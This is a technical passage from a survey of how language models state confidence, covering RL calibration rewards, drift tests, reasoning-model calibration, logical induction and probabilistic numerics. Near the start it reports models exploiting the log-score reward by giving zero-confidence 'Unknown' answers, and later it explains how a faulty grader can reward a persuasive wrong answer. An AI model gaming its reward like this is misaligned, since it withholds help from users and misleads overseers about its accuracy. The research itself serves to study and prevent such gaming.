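Damani and colleagues first saw a model exploit the log score in a toy task, where it had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The answer was usually uncertain, and the model trained with the log reward learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, a model trained with the same reward showed no sign of this exploit. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the model trained with the squared-error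 reward.

Tan and colleagues found the problem on real questions with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. These are some of its accuracies after training:

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA with missing sources, easy | HotpotQA with missing sources, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 74.8% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
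| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

When the training penalty was twice the squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easier HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that the model will give up on questions it is unlikely to get right. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. That reply is honest, but if the model could have given an answer with a 40% chance of being right and said so, the user is worse off.

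The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn the trick. Both flawed rewards lowered accuracy on BigMath only slightly or somewhat, but ruined it on DeepMath. Since the squared-error reward lowers accuracy so little, there is little reason to risk using either of them.

### Choosing which way to err

Tan and colleagues also show how the exam rule that Kalai and colleagues propose leads to rewards for stated confidence. Suppose a model faces the same question at every threshold $t$, and answers whenever $t$ is below its confidence $c$. If $w(t)$ is the weight of each threshold, the total rewards for a correct and a wrong answer are

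$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

The weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, which is the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Equal weights give $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, which penalizes confident mistakes much more severely.

All the rewards in this family are highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true probability. They differ in how much they penalise a model that falls short of this. Squared error penalises ten points of overconfidence and ten points of underconfidence equally. Other weights penalise one more than the other, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction with the smaller penalty. This could be useful where a confident mistake is especially harmful, although a reward that pushes confidence down doesn't guarantee a safety margin of any particular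 size.

A reward that is sound in theory can also lower accuracy in practice. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-3B solved 22.6% of the medium DeepMath problems, compared with 39.4% when rewarded for correctness alone.

Other successors change what the model must state. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a reward based on the Brier score but uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from the same combined reward and studies models that reason about a distribution of answers.

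### Does the model assess its own answer?

A model could earn much of the confidence reward just by learning how hard each topic is. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on labels that reflected this difficulty. To test whether it had learned anything more, they compared it with a simple formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's Brier score was clearly better than the formula's on multiplication and division, but only slightly better on questions with many right answers (0.290 compared with 0.297).

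Scoring each answer separately rewards a model for giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, not just for matching its average accuracy. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, the flat model, which gives 70% to everything, averages 0.49 per question. The two-level model, which gives 98% to easy questions and 42% to hard ones, averages 0.57. A model with the same accuracy that recognised all its mistakes would average 0.70. Training's ability to reach the higher figures depends on whether the model has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

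There is some evidence that stated confidence depends partly on the particular solution. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question and found that confidence varied noticeably more between solutions than between repeated assessments of one solution. They also chose answers by a vote among the solutions. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, on average over seven question sets. If confidence had reflected only the topic or the question, every solution to a question would have had about the same weight and the result would hardly have changed.

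But the model may be judging its written solution as any reader could, without using anything specific to the computation that produced it. A separate network that read the correctness-trained model's solutions ranked them by likely correctness almost as well as the model itself did on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.66 compared with 0.69), and better on maths (0.78 compared with 0.67). Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the text.

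This matters mainly when a model gives a product immediately, with no written steps to base its confidence on. In worked problems, a confidence based on the steps is still useful. The clearest test would again use products with the same number of digits and carries, this time on a model trained on such products with the squared-error reward.

### What if the grader is wrong?

The reward depends on the grader's mark, so training teaches the model to predict the mark, which isn't always the truth. If the grader accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the confidence that earns the most is

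$$c = ap + b(1-p)$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.2$, an answer with a 60% chance of being right should get 65%, and one with a 10% chance should get 27.5%. The model would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who tested it with the same grader.

A faulty grader can also change which answer the model learns to give. If a correct answer has a 60% chance of passing and a persuasive wrong one has a 70% chance, the expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.49, so training favours the wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may sometimes accept a bluff.

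The obvious remedy for marking errors is to train on questions that a computer can mark. Damani and colleagues found that marking errors in maths datasets could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, where automatic marking is nearly perfect. Calculations are therefore among the best questions for this training. If developers know the grader's two error rates, and those rates don't vary between questions, they can also correct the confidence afterwards, as they would a measured accuracy. Neither remedy helps much with questions that nobody can mark, such as open conjectures.

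### Can later training undo the gain?

Later stages of training can make a model's confidence less accurate. OpenAI's 2023 charts, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, training on correctness alone raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on new question sets from 0.40 to 0.46 for a model trained on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 for one trained on maths.

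These results concern models that had not been trained to state accurate confidence, so they aren't direct evidence that the effect of such training fades with further training. That would be unsurprising, because a reward for correctness alone does not favor accurate confidence. If further training changed how often the model is right, even unchanged confidence numbers would become inaccurate.

Developers can avoid this by keeping confidence in the reward whenever they train for correctness, which lowered accuracy by less than one point in the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. They can also train the confidence last, with the answers fixed, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do. When Damani and colleagues did something similar after ordinary training on correctness, the ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but the AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Training confidence last may therefore correct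 the average confidence without helping much to identify wrong answers. All of these reinforcement-learning experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters, so the trade-off could differ for the much larger models most people use.

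## Does more computation make confidence more accurate?

A developer can give a model more time to work instead of training it to state better confidence. The model's computational uncertainty should shrink as it works. If it is 60% sure of a product it gave immediately, then after writing out the multiplication it should be close to certain either that the product is right or that it is wrong. A developer can therefore find faults in a model's confidence without knowing the right answers, by comparing its confidence before and after the extra work.

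### The no-drift test

Take a fixed statement, such as "4,387 × 6,952 is 30,498,424". Let $c_1$ be the confidence in it now and $c_2$ the confidence after more work. For a calibrated reasoner that uses all it has learned so far,

$$\mathbb{E}[c_2 \mid c_1] = c_1$$

With more computation, the confidence in each statement will move towards 0 or 1, but over many statements that start at 60%, the average should stay at 60%, because a calibrated early confidence is already the average of the confidences the model might reach later. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

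Suppose a model gives 1,000 products with 60% confidence each, and 600 are right. It then applies an old check called casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by 9. Both 4,387 and 6,952 leave a remainder of 4, and 4 × 4 = 16 leaves 7, so the right product must leave 7 as well. The number 30,498,424 does, while 30,498,324 leaves 6. All 600 right products pass this check, and suppose 40 of the 400 wrong ones pass by luck:

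| Result of the check | Right | Wrong | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 600 | 40 | 94% |
| Fail | 0 | 360 | 0% |

The average new confidence is 0.64 × 94% + 0.36 × 0%, which is still 60%.

Now suppose the average had risen to 75%. The products are the same, so the share that are right hasn't changed, and 60% and 75% can't both match it. The later figure is too high if 600 are right, and the earlier one was too low if 750 are. Anyone who trusts the later figure and knows the average will rise should say 75% from the start, without doing the check. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computation, develops a related idea.

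Passing the test doesn't prove much, because a model that ignores the extra work and repeats its 60% confidence also passes. The test also applies only if the statement being judged stays the same. If a model uses the extra computation to correct its answers and its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its confidence in its answers should rise too. In that case, confidence in the answers that stay wrong is a more useful sign. In the example, average confidence in the wrong products falls from 60% to about 9%. If the answers don't change and confidence is calibrated at both stages, average confidence in the wrong ones cannot rise.

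### Drift in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ran a version of this test on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions from an internet forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the text supported the statement, from 0 to 1. The score is the slope $\beta_1$ in a regression of the change in belief on the earlier belief:

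$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{earlier}} + \varepsilon$$

Without drift, the slope is zero. A slope of 0.1 means that at each step a belief at 80% rises by 3 points more than a belief at 50%. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 with no special prompt to 0.072.

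A positive slope could mean that the early beliefs were too close to 50% or that the later ones were too extreme. The second explanation fits the forecasts better, because set-ups with larger slopes also tended to have worse Brier scores. The slope misses some kinds of drift, though. If every belief rose by 10 points, $\beta_0$ would absorb the change and the slope would be zero. GPT-4o judged the text, so part of the effect may come from arguments sounding more one-sided as they go on. None of the questions were calculations.

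### Do reasoning models state better confidence?

A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write long working, called a trace, before it answers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with ordinary chat models built on the same 32-billion-parameter networks. Every model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and finally chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Here are two of the pairs, with the reasoning model second in each:

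| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| Trivia | R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Google queries | GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.643 |
| Google queries | GLM-Z1 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.251 | 0.721 |

In the second pair, GLM-Z1 got fewer questions right but was still better calibrated, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain. The results on maths, which matter more for approximation error, were also mostly better. On one set of multiple-choice maths questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.121, compared with 0.170 for Qwen2.5-Instruct.

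In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. These models tended to give 95% confidence when their result was among the listed options and 85% when they had to pick the closest one. A calculated result that isn't on the list must be wrong, so its absence is a good reason for doubt, although Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage.

The researchers cut the traces short at different points and made the model answer at once. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. On the Google queries, R1-Distill-Qwen had an accuracy of 45.7% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.359 with no reasoning, and 49.1% and 0.195 with the full trace. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence fell from about 82% to 69%. This drift is also predictable, but it is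 downward, so the immediate figure was too high.

The improvement seems to come from considering other answers and backtracking. When GPT-4.1 edited those passages out of the traces, the ECE on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning. Removing the model's discussion of its own confidence raised it only to 0.063. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on trivia, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

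### Does longer reasoning help further?

Yoon and colleagues also forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of the trace, but this did not reliably improve calibration. Other studies found that calibration can get worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the ECE by 5.5 points. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose much more.

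Even the improvement on GPQA is less impressive than it looks. If the models were overconfident throughout, the ECE equals their average confidence minus their accuracy, so their confidence must have risen by about 5 points. Their calibration improved because accuracy rose more than confidence, which was already too high.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. More reasoning raised o3-mini's confidence in these answers by 7 points and Claude's by 2. By the argument above, this confidence should have fallen if the answers stayed the same.

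Asking for criticism helped in some cases. A fresh copy of the model read the trace, looked for flaws, and gave a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a more negative result. They asked models to guess the confidence level that scientists had assigned to each of 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). As the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its average overestimate of the scientists' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. Its accuracy started at 41.7%, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens.

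### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Lacombe and colleagues measured how well a model guesses the experts' confidence. A model that guesses "very high" where the experts wrote "medium" overrates the evidence for a statement, but it may be unsure of its guess, so their result is weak evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers. Results for stated confidence also may not hold for token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two in instruction-tuned models, even after averaging over whole tasks and prompts.

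Another difference is that Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, whereas Mei and colleagues compared a lot of reasoning with less. Both results could be true if considering the first few alternatives removes some of a model's unjustified confidence, and further reasoning mostly adds arguments for an answer it has already chosen. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and questions.

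Whether more computation helps also depends on the task. More work can correct a calculation, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. When the model lacks the fact, it may treat a long trace as evidence for its answer even though the trace contains nothing new. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training on reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence on tasks that need reasoning, but that the trained models said "I don't know" much less often on factual questions. Right-or-wrong grading during training could explain this, because it rewards guessing.

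For approximation error, the evidence therefore favours letting the model do at least some reasoning, and is against taking its rising confidence at face value when the answer stays the same. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Trace length as a signal

The length of a trace can also indicate whether the answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. The two groups' lengths overlapped a lot, so length alone is not enough to judge a single answer.

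Models write more on hard problems and get more of those wrong, so the link between long reasoning and mistakes doesn't mean that the length causes the mistakes. Making a model stop early on a hard problem would shorten the trace without making the problem easier. Zeng and colleagues found that models also state higher confidence after shorter reasoning, which makes sense because they write less on easier problems.

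Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well trace length separates correct from incorrect answers in eight open models, each of which made eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with or without extended reasoning, so he could compare the two modes within the same model. Trace length had an AUROC of 0.757–0.965 on open-ended maths problems but only 0.521–0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026), whom Althoubi cites, had found that length was informative mainly in models trained to reason. Althoubi saw no such difference on open-ended competition maths, where the average AUROC was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. He attributes the disagreement to question type, because answer length varies little on multiple-choice tests.

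Some signals that look more sophisticated are proxies for length. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on competition maths, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Length also transferred badly to other question sets, where its AUROC fell by 0.079–0.220 in all eight models.

### Filtering reasoning by confidence

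A model can also spend more computation on many separate attempts, or traces, and keep the best ones. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) proposes using the model's internal confidence to filter out weak traces. Suppose four of ten traces reach the right answer and the other six all reach the same wrong one. A plain vote picks the wrong answer, but if a filter keeps the five most confident traces and these include all four right ones, the right answer wins four votes to one.

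This works only if confidence separates right from wrong traces on the same problem. A signal can have a high AUROC because it is high on easy problems and low on hard ones, and then all ten traces for a problem will have about the same confidence. Keeping the five most confident would be like choosing at random, and the right answer would win only 26% of the time. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty falls similarly over right and wrong traces. The average curves differ in places, though, and the study reports that the shape of the curve strongly predicts correctness in maths and logic.

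Althoubi tested a milder method in which every trace votes but confident ones count for more. In 280 combinations of method, model and question set, none was significantly better than a plain vote. Weighting rarely changed the winning answer, and when the two votes disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi did not test discarding traces, so these results don't rule out a benefit from doing so.

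He also found that reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. On competition maths, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The effect remained when he compared only problems that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning. One possible explanation is that longer reasoning removes random slips but leaves errors caused by a wrong method, which comparing samples can't reveal.

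A high probability for the final answer can be a bad sign. In a formula combining six signals, it counted in favour of Qwen3-8B's answers without reasoning but against its answers with reasoning. This reversal did not appear in the larger Qwen3-32B. The probability may reflect only that the answer follows from the working, as in the maths solutions that Ma and colleagues studied.

### When to answer, continue or decline

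If confidence is accurate enough, a system can use it to decide how long to work on each question. It answers at once when confidence is high, works longer when it isn't, and declines if the doubt remains. The casting-out-nines example shows how this can improve a score even though average confidence stays the same. Under the exam rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. Before the check, the model should decline all 1,000 questions. After it, the model can answer the 640 that passed, gaining 600 points and losing 360, for a total of 240. It can then use its remaining time on the 360 that failed.

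The rule needs confidence that is accurate near the threshold, which good ranking doesn't guarantee. Althoubi fitted a formula for confidence to one family of models and applied it to others. The ranking mostly carried over, but a formula fitted to Google's Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo 3 itself. He also cites a test by Ding (2026) that used confidence to choose among three models of increasing strength. Choosing by confidence scored 0.36, while sending every question to the middle model scored 0.40.

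Models may also decline too rarely. Zeng and colleagues found a drop in "I don't know" replies, which suggests that reasoning models often use the extra time to produce an answer when they should decline. It is probably safer to use a separate rule for when to decline, fitted to graded answers from the same model on the same kind of question, than to leave the choice to the model.

### Running code and checking proofs

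For many calculations, the best use of extra computation is to compute the answer exactly. A model that writes and runs a one-line program for 4,387 × 6,952 gets the exact product, and its confidence can rise to nearly 100%. Exact products also make it easy to test the confidence the model gave its earlier answers. If that confidence was calibrated, about 60% of the products it gave with 60% confidence should match the program's output.

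Even with exact arithmetic, the model may have set up the wrong calculation. If it turns word problems into the right program 95% of the time, its confidence in the result should be about 95%. Running the same program again doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Writing a second program from scratch might, but it helps less if the model tends to misread the question the same way each time.

In an extreme case, Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 climate statements in one file. After several prompts, it wrote a short program that assigned confidence levels by keyword, such as "high" for sentences containing "very likely". The computer followed this rule exactly, so all of the error came from the rule, which matched the scientists on 40.7% of the statements.

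Access to a search engine helped much more on the same task, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked evidence, not reasoning. But the IPCC reports are public and print each confidence level right after the statement, so some searches may have found the printed answer.

A model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a proof checker will accept it only if every step follows from the rules. An accepted proof leaves almost no doubt about the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that this statement matches the original question. For example, mathematicians don't know whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal statement is that for every number $n$, there is such a pair above $n$. If the model leaves out "above $n$", then 3 and 5 are enough for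 every $n$, and the checker will accept a proof that only shows that one such pair exists.

Questions about harm are harder to set up correctly, because they depend on facts about the world as well as on logic. A program can calculate exactly how much of a drug will be in a patient's blood after six hours, given an equation for how fast the body removes it. But if the equation leaves out an interaction with another medicine, the result will be wrong, and running the program for longer won't correct it.

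## How can a reasoner with limited computation assign probabilities?

People and models often have to give a probability before a calculation is finished. Standard probability theory doesn't help here, because it requires certainty about anything that logic settles. The two main ways around this are logical induction, which extends the theory of betting to reasoners who haven't proved everything yet, and probabilistic numerics, which puts error bars on unfinished calculations. They are the clearest accounts of what it would mean to be calibrated about a calculation, though neither was designed for language models.

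### The problem of logical uncertainty

By the rules of probability, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone certain of those rules must be just as certain about the digit. If the digit is not a 7, a similar argument gives the statement that it is a 7 probability 0. The obvious answer for someone who hasn't calculated the digit is 10%, but that breaks the rules of probability in either case.

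The example comes from *Logical Induction* by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), who use the term "logical uncertainty" for computational uncertainty about statements that a proof or calculation could settle.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker consistency rule for reasoners who can't deduce everything. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule about implication until someone has proved that the implication holds. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, Hacking's suggestion doesn't determine what the probability should be before the proof. For example, a reasoner could give the digit of π a 97% chance of being a 7 without breaking any rule.

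A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, describes two things a good reasoner should do before it can prove an answer. One is to respect logical relations. A program's output can't be both odd and even, so the probabilities of those two results should add up to at most 1. The other is to use frequencies, for example by giving a distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being a 7. MIRI's researchers had found a method for each, but the methods were very different and hard to combine.

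### Logical induction

Logical induction treats a probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true, as Ramsey and de Finetti did. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner publishes a price for every statement. Computer programs called traders buy and sell tickets based on the prices so far.

Instead of a bookmaker who knows every logical truth, Garrabrant and colleagues allow only traders that are efficiently computable, which means that the time a trader needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. Let $T_i$ be a trader's orders on day $i$, and let $D_n$ be the statements proved by day $n$. The trader's possible net worths are

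$$\Bigl\{\,\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Bigr) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \Bigr\}$$

where $\mathbb{W}$ is any way of marking statements true or false that the proofs so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the prices if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Suppose a reasoner always prices a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Once the prover proves the statement, every ticket is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader's possible losses stop growing on the day of the proof, so it exploits the prices.

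A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce one for any theorem prover. For any single trader, there are prices that leave it with no profitable trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and finds such prices for the combined trader.

Consider an endless list of statements that a particular digit of π is a 7, where each digit is too far out for anyone to calculate in time. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell a ticket on each statement and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per ticket. It could limit its risk by waiting for old tickets to be settled before selling new ones. The price therefore can't stay at 30 cents, and a similar argument rules out 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price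 approaches 10 cents, assuming that no efficient rule can pick out digits that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten. When the prover eventually settles a digit, the price of that ticket moves towards $0 or $1.

A logical inductor can also become confident in statements before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. For each input, running the program proves the statement that the output is 0, 1 or 2. The inductor's probabilities for these statements approach 1 long before anyone could run the program on the later inputs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

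### What it guarantees about calibration

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three main results about calibration. They apply to any endless list of statements that a program can generate efficiently, provided the theorem prover eventually settles each one:

- Take all the statements that get a price close to 80%, and suppose there are infinitely many. If the share of them that are true settles down to some value, that value is about 80%.
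- Take any infinite selection of statements that an efficient rule can pick out, where the rule may also use the prices. If the average gap between price and truth settles down, it settles at zero. Multicalibration sets a similar requirement for a finite test.
- If there is always time to work out how the earlier statements in the selection turned out before pricing the next one, the average gap does settle at zero.

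The condition about settling down is needed because many statements can depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and each group has its own unpredictable digit of π that decides whether all its statements are true or all are false. The right probability for every statement is 50%. But if the first three groups are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true. If the fifth group is false, only 9% of the first 11,111 are true. A language model could produce a similar pattern if one faulty rule affects a long run of answers.

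None of these results guarantees anything by a particular day. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices on the first trillion days with nonsense and the inductor would still meet the definition, because a finite number of days can change a trader's profit by only a finite amount. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the known bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor.

The amount of computation required is also a problem, and part of it is unavoidable. Consider a statement that is true exactly when the price the inductor gives it is below 50 cents. A trader that could calculate the price in advance would buy if it was below 50 cents, sell otherwise, and gain at least 50 cents either way. With an endless supply of such statements, its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to use more computation than the traders it protects against. Garrabrant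 and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical, uses its resources inefficiently, and doesn't choose which questions deserve more thought.

A logical inductor must eventually price correct products near $1. Multiplication is efficient, so the permitted traders include some that can multiply, and a reasoner that went on pricing correct products at 60 cents would lose money to them. To describe a model that answers at once, one would have to limit the traders much further, perhaps to those that can count digits and carries but can't multiply. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the polynomial limit on traders isn't crucial to the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that stricter limits would make the reasoner faster but less capable.

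### Treating a computation as data

Probabilistic numerics deals with narrower questions, such as the value of an integral, and can give useful error bars after a few steps. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) traces the field's foundations to papers by Larkin, Kadane, Diaconis and O'Hagan between 1972 and 1992. The main idea is to treat each step of a computation as a measurement of the answer, as Hennig, Osborne and Girolami explain in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015). For example, a computer can calculate the height of a curve at any one point almost instantly, but the exact area under the curve depends on infinitely many heights. The calculated heights are the data used to estimate the unknown area.

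Bayesian quadrature models the curve as a Gaussian process with a kernel $k$. Let $y$ be the heights calculated at the points $x_1, \dots, x_m$, let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between these points, and let $z_i = \int k(x, x_i)\,dx$. If the curve has mean zero before any heights are known, the area $F$ has a normal distribution:

$$F \mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(z^\top K^{-1} y,\;\; \iint k(x,x')\,dx\,dx' - z^\top K^{-1} z\right)$$

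The integral of $e^{-x^2}$ from 0 to 1 makes a short example, since it has no simple formula. At 0, 0.5 and 1, the heights are 1, 0.779 and 0.368. Suppose we assume that the curve moves like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The best guess between two known heights is then a straight line, and the estimate is the one given by the trapezoid rule taught in schools:

$$\hat F = 0.5\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + 0.779 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.368\right) = 0.731$$

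With $N$ equal intervals, the standard deviation of the area is $\sigma/(\sqrt{12}\,N)$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the curve varies. The best-fitting $\sigma$ here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in height, $\sqrt{0.221^2 + 0.411^2} = 0.467$. The estimated area is 0.731, with a standard deviation of 0.067. The true area is 0.747, which is well within one standard deviation of the estimate.

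Brownian motion is much rougher than this curve, so the error bar is too wide, and it gets wider relative to the actual error as the calculation continues. With eight intervals, the actual error is about 16 times smaller, but the standard deviation is only about 8 times smaller. Hennig and colleagues found the same mismatch on a more complicated curve.

The smooth kernel described earlier, $\sigma^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, gives a different answer from the same three heights. The table uses a length scale $\ell$ of 0.5 and the value of $\sigma$ that best fits the heights. The last column shows what would happen if the curve also had a triangular spike between two of the points, 0.1 wide and 5 high, which would add 0.25 to the area:

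| Kernel | Estimate | Standard deviation | Actual error | Error with a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough (Brownian motion) | 0.731 | 0.067 | 0.2 standard deviations | 3.9 standard deviations |
| Smooth | 0.750 | 0.013 | 0.3 standard deviations | 19 standard deviations |

The smooth kernel is more accurate and its error bar is one-fifth as wide, which is justified for this curve. But the spike changes none of the three heights, so it would not widen either error bar. When Hennig and colleagues drew a curve at random from a rough kernel, the error bars from that kernel were perfectly calibrated and those from the smooth kernel were strongly overconfident. Testing several kernels on the calculated heights can help choose between them, but it takes extra computation.

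### Limited data and limited computation

Gaussian processes also have approximation error. Estimating a function from $n$ measurements $y$ requires solving $\hat K v = y$, where $\hat K$ contains the kernel values between all the measured points plus the variance of the measurement noise. The computation grows as $n^3$, so people with large datasets use approximations and usually treat the result as exact. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, instead treat the solution $v$ as unknown and learn about it step by step.

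Each step computes one weighted sum of the remaining errors in the equations and updates the estimate of $v$ by Bayes' rule. After $i$ steps, the method has a matrix $C_i$ that approximates $\hat K^{-1}$. Its variance for the function at a new point $x$ is

$$\underbrace{k(x,x) - k_x^\top \hat K^{-1} k_x}_{\text{limited data}} \;+\; \underbrace{k_x^\top \bigl(\hat K^{-1} - C_i\bigr)\, k_x}_{\text{limited computation}} \;=\; k(x,x) - k_x^\top C_i\, k_x$$

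where $k_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the measured points. The second part shrinks to zero after at most $n$ steps, which leaves the variance of the exact answer.

Suppose a function has a variance of 1 everywhere and we have two noise-free measurements of it. The new point has a covariance of 0.8 with the first measurement and 0.6 with the second, and the measurements have a covariance of 0.5 with each other. The exact answer, which uses both measurements, has a variance of 0.307. If the computer has used only the first measurement so far, the total variance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and the extra 0.053 comes from unfinished computation.

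In this example, a measurement that the computer hasn't used yet has the same effect as one that nobody has made, except that the computer can remove the extra 0.053 without any new data. Finding that figure requires $\hat K^{-1}$, the large calculation that the method avoids, but finding the total doesn't, because $\hat K^{-1}$ cancels out. A user therefore gets the exact combined uncertainty, but can't tell whether more data or more computation would help without doing that large calculation.

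Wenger and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If $h$ is the true function and $\mu_i$ the estimate after $i$ steps, then at any new point

$$|h(x) - \mu_i(x)| \;\le\; \lVert h \rVert \,\sqrt{k_i(x,x) + \sigma^2}$$

where $k_i(x,x)$ is the total variance and $\sigma^2$ is now the noise variance. The size $\lVert h \rVert$ measures how irregular the function is by the standards of the kernel. The limit holds only if the function belongs to the family that the kernel defines, and a user who doesn't know $\lVert h \rVert$ can't turn it into a number. These error bars depend on the assumed kernel just as those for the integral do.

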